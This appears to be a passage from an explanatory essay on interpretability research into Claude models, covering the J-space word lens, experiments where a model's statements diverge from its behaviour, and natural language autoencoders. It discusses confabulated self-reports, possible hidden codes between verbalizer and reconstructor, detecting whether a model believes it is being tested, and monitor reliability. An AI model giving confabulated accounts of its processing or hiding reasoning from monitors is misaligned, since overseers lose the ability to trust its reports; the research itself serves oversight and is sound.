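Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens, called its J-lens vector. The *J-space* consists of the activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the sums could reproduce almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries.

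Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a real activation the J-space contains by looking for the few word vectors that together best approximated the activation. They counted how many vectors they could add before another one helped no more than a random direction would. The count was typically about 25 in the middle layers. Together, these vectors never accounted for more than 10% of a layer's variance, a measure of how much its activations differ from their average.

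The 25 active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read just the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of 80 related words, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens after Claude had read only the first few. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared at a time across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens almost immediately.

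A model may be able to describe more than a tenth of what matters in its processing, because part of an activation can account for little of the variance and still strongly affect the model's output. The researchers made vectors for whole concepts, much as in Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, and found that typically only 6 or 7% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped only the J-space parts of two concepts, the new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainders instead, this happened in only 5%.

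The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so this result is less surprising than it looks. But the same thing happened with two-step questions, where the middle step never had to appear as a word. Exchanging the J-space part of that step changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for exchanging the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

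### What a model can do without its J-space

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would disrupt its internal processing and not just its output.

Claude could still write fluently. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and finding answers in SQuAD's paragraphs. But it did much worse on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and questions with an unspoken middle step, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate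 results internally.

If these results carry over to the Mara story, a model without its J-space could still find the phrase that gives the letter's first location. It would be more likely to fail to explain why Mara opened the drawer, because that requires combining Tom's act with her absence. The results also make it harder to define understanding by a test, because losing the J-space would hardly lower a model's score on questions like those in SQuAD.

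Three Claude models normally used a lot of language about experience when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. Removing a smaller part of the J-space made these descriptions more detached and mechanical. It had the same effect when the models described a person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore influences whether a model uses the language of experience about itself or others. The change in style doesn't show which description of the model's processing is more accurate.

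### The Spanish passage

The clearest evidence that what a model says can differ from what it does comes from passages whose language was obvious but never named. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with various tasks. They replaced the word vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
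|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

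The model now named the wrong language and drew conclusions that fitted its mistake, but it went on writing Spanish. It also still noticed the French sentence, which should not have stood out in a passage it called French. The pattern was similar across eight passages. In the first four kinds of task, the model's responses followed the exchange in nearly every trial, while its responses in the last two hardly changed.

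"Spanish" was among the top words in the lens in all of these tasks, including the ones that did not depend on it. So even when nobody interferes and the model correctly says that a passage is in Spanish, its statement doesn't describe what keeps it writing Spanish. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't rely on the representation the model uses to name the language. The model may still rely on another representation of Spanish, because the researchers did not directly alter the activations at the words of the passage, and the model could probably continue from those.

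A second experiment found that the model used information that did not appear in the lens. To continue a text with lines of even length, Claude has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While it was continuing the text, no numbers appeared among the top words. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. Claude answered 65, and when asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed its answer from F to S. The swap did not affect where it broke the lines.

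Both experiments show that a model's statements and behaviour can depend on different states. Because they rely on artificial changes, they don't show how often the two disagree in ordinary use. A model might continue the Mara story sensibly, with Mara searching the room and then asking Tom, yet give a wrong answer when asked what she believes. Either result alone would be incomplete evidence. Someone who holds a functional account would need to know whether the model's representation of Mara's belief affects the continuation, the answer or both, since a state's role includes everything it influences.

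### What the lens cannot show

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name a concept directly only if a single token stands for it. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text given to a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no short name may not appear clearly at all. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit explains some of the cases where exchanging two words had no effect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes deriving a direction for each candidate phrase from its text, then ranking the phrases by how well they match an activation. This partly solves the problem, but someone has to think of the candidate phrases first.

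This limitation makes it hard to settle the dispute about new words. Ordinary words such as "spider" appear often, which counts against the strongest version of Hewitt and colleagues' premise, at least for language models, which learn from human writing. But the lens would return ordinary words even if a model also had many concepts of its own, because it can return no others. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, who cannot tell whether they reflect noise, concepts without a name, or something the researchers have not recognised.

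In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly unreadable. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words yet. They could also contain such information in a form the lens misses, since J describes an average effect on the final layer and the early layers are furthest from it.

The lens produces a list without any structure, which is a more serious limitation for reading. "Letter", "burned", "drawer" and "Mara" could all appear on the list whether the model represents Mara as mistaken or as having burned the letter herself, so the list would not show whether the model separates what happened from what Mara believes. The researchers think it plausible that the model structures these concepts this way and that the lens cannot detect it.

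### A comparison with the human brain

The study's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They see the same division of labour in people, who parse sentences and keep their balance automatically but can report and reason about only a small part of what their brains process.

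They were in contact with the Anthropic team while the study was still changing, and some of its experiments grew out of their suggestions. In one, the model read passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It had to name the country or, in another version, a different country. Removing the vector for "France" from the earlier J-space layers had almost no effect on the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to wrongly answer "France" in the second. This resembles how people need deliberate control to hold back an obvious answer.

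Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the brain and language models. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once per token. The J-space has no dedicated units and shares its activations with everything else the model represents. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they considered unproven for the J-space. Later tests partly addressed this doubt. When researchers fed a model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the blend in proportion, but from the middle layers on, the activations settled on one country or the other.

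They think the J-space is probably prone to confabulation, as humans are, and cite Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers. They acknowledge that researchers have not documented this well enough for the J-space. If they are right, the J-space may give a model access to intermediate results such as "spider" or 21, but not to the steps that produced them.

### Turning an activation into English and back

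A *natural language autoencoder* is meant to express an activation in whole sentences, which could avoid some of the limits of a word list. Šekrst and Geld describe the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2026. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation where it would normally receive a word's vector, and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The *reconstructor* produces an estimate of the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when this estimate is close to the original.

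Researchers measure success by the share of variance that the reconstruction recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of the activations in the test. If guessing the average gave a squared error of 10 and the reconstructions gave a squared error of 3, the share would be 0.7. For three Claude models, the share was between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each autoencoder covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

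These figures are much higher than the J-space's 10%, but they measure something different. The J-space figure covers only what a few word vectors add up to, while the reconstructor is part of a copy of the model and can fill in much that the description leaves out. If the description quoted "put it in the stove and lit it", the reconstructor could recover much of the activation just by processing those words again. A share of 0.7 therefore does not mean the description expresses 70% of what the activation contains.

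Reconstruction doesn't require readable English either, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the developers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, and later penalised it for moving too far from that style. They also paraphrased descriptions to look for hidden codes and found little evidence of any.

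One of their tests used the kind of couplet in which Claude plans its rhyme in advance. The description at the line break mentioned an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between these activations to the model's own. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is a much stricter test than reconstruction, because the edited description predicted what the model would do.

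### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation, not that everything in the description is true. In the first part of their example description, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". In the second part, the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might barely change the reconstruction score.

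A description of the model's activation on the Mara story might read "a letter in a lit stove; the model is working out that Mara does not know". The first half could be enough to recover the activation even if the second half were invented. A reader would probably find the second half more interesting and believe it because the first half was right.

The developers removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, which suggests that accuracy helps. But removing a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that words help reconstruction by being close to the right subject, and that true claims help most because they are usually closest. Both trends were noisy, and the test did not include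 claims about what the model was doing or why. The rate of invented details stayed about the same during training, though it should have fallen if true claims helped reconstruction much more than false ones.

Other groups have found similar problems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test by Chalnev in which simple probes were better than the autoencoders' descriptions for classifying activations, although the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. It also reports Anurin's finding that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise the text the model has read, and rely heavily on quotations that do not occur in it.

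The developers anticipated much of this, warning that descriptions contain invented details, that false claims about a model's processing are harder to detect than false claims about the text, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation does not contain. They recommend looking for recurring themes and checking each description by another method, as they did in their own case studies. In one, descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the developers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. In another, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated an earlier answer, and a separate analysis of its internal features confirmed the description's claim.

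These checks are good evidence that the descriptions have some value. Šekrst and Geld accept the checks, but point out that they are hardest to carry out where people most want to use the method, for example to learn whether a model believes it is being tested. The developers compared tests with real use, made prompts more realistic, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and the descriptions changed as expected each time. Some state therefore distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it might represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

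Critics also worry about *text inversion*, in which a verbalizer guesses the text near an activation and rewrites it without using anything else the activation contains. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers can test for this with models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original revealed the secret word for most of the models, which is hard to explain by text inversion alone. But finding a word represented in a model's state doesn't show that the method can explain how a model reached a conclusion.

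Šekrst and Geld propose making the "mouse" test a routine check. If a description included the claim that the model expected Mara to look in the drawer, a researcher could change "drawer" to "stove" and reconstruct both versions. If the reconstructions were the same, the score would not support that claim. If they differed, the researcher could add the difference to the model's activations and ask where Mara will look. The Spanish passage is a reason to have the model continue the story as well, because the change might alter its answer while Mara still walked to the drawer in the continuation.
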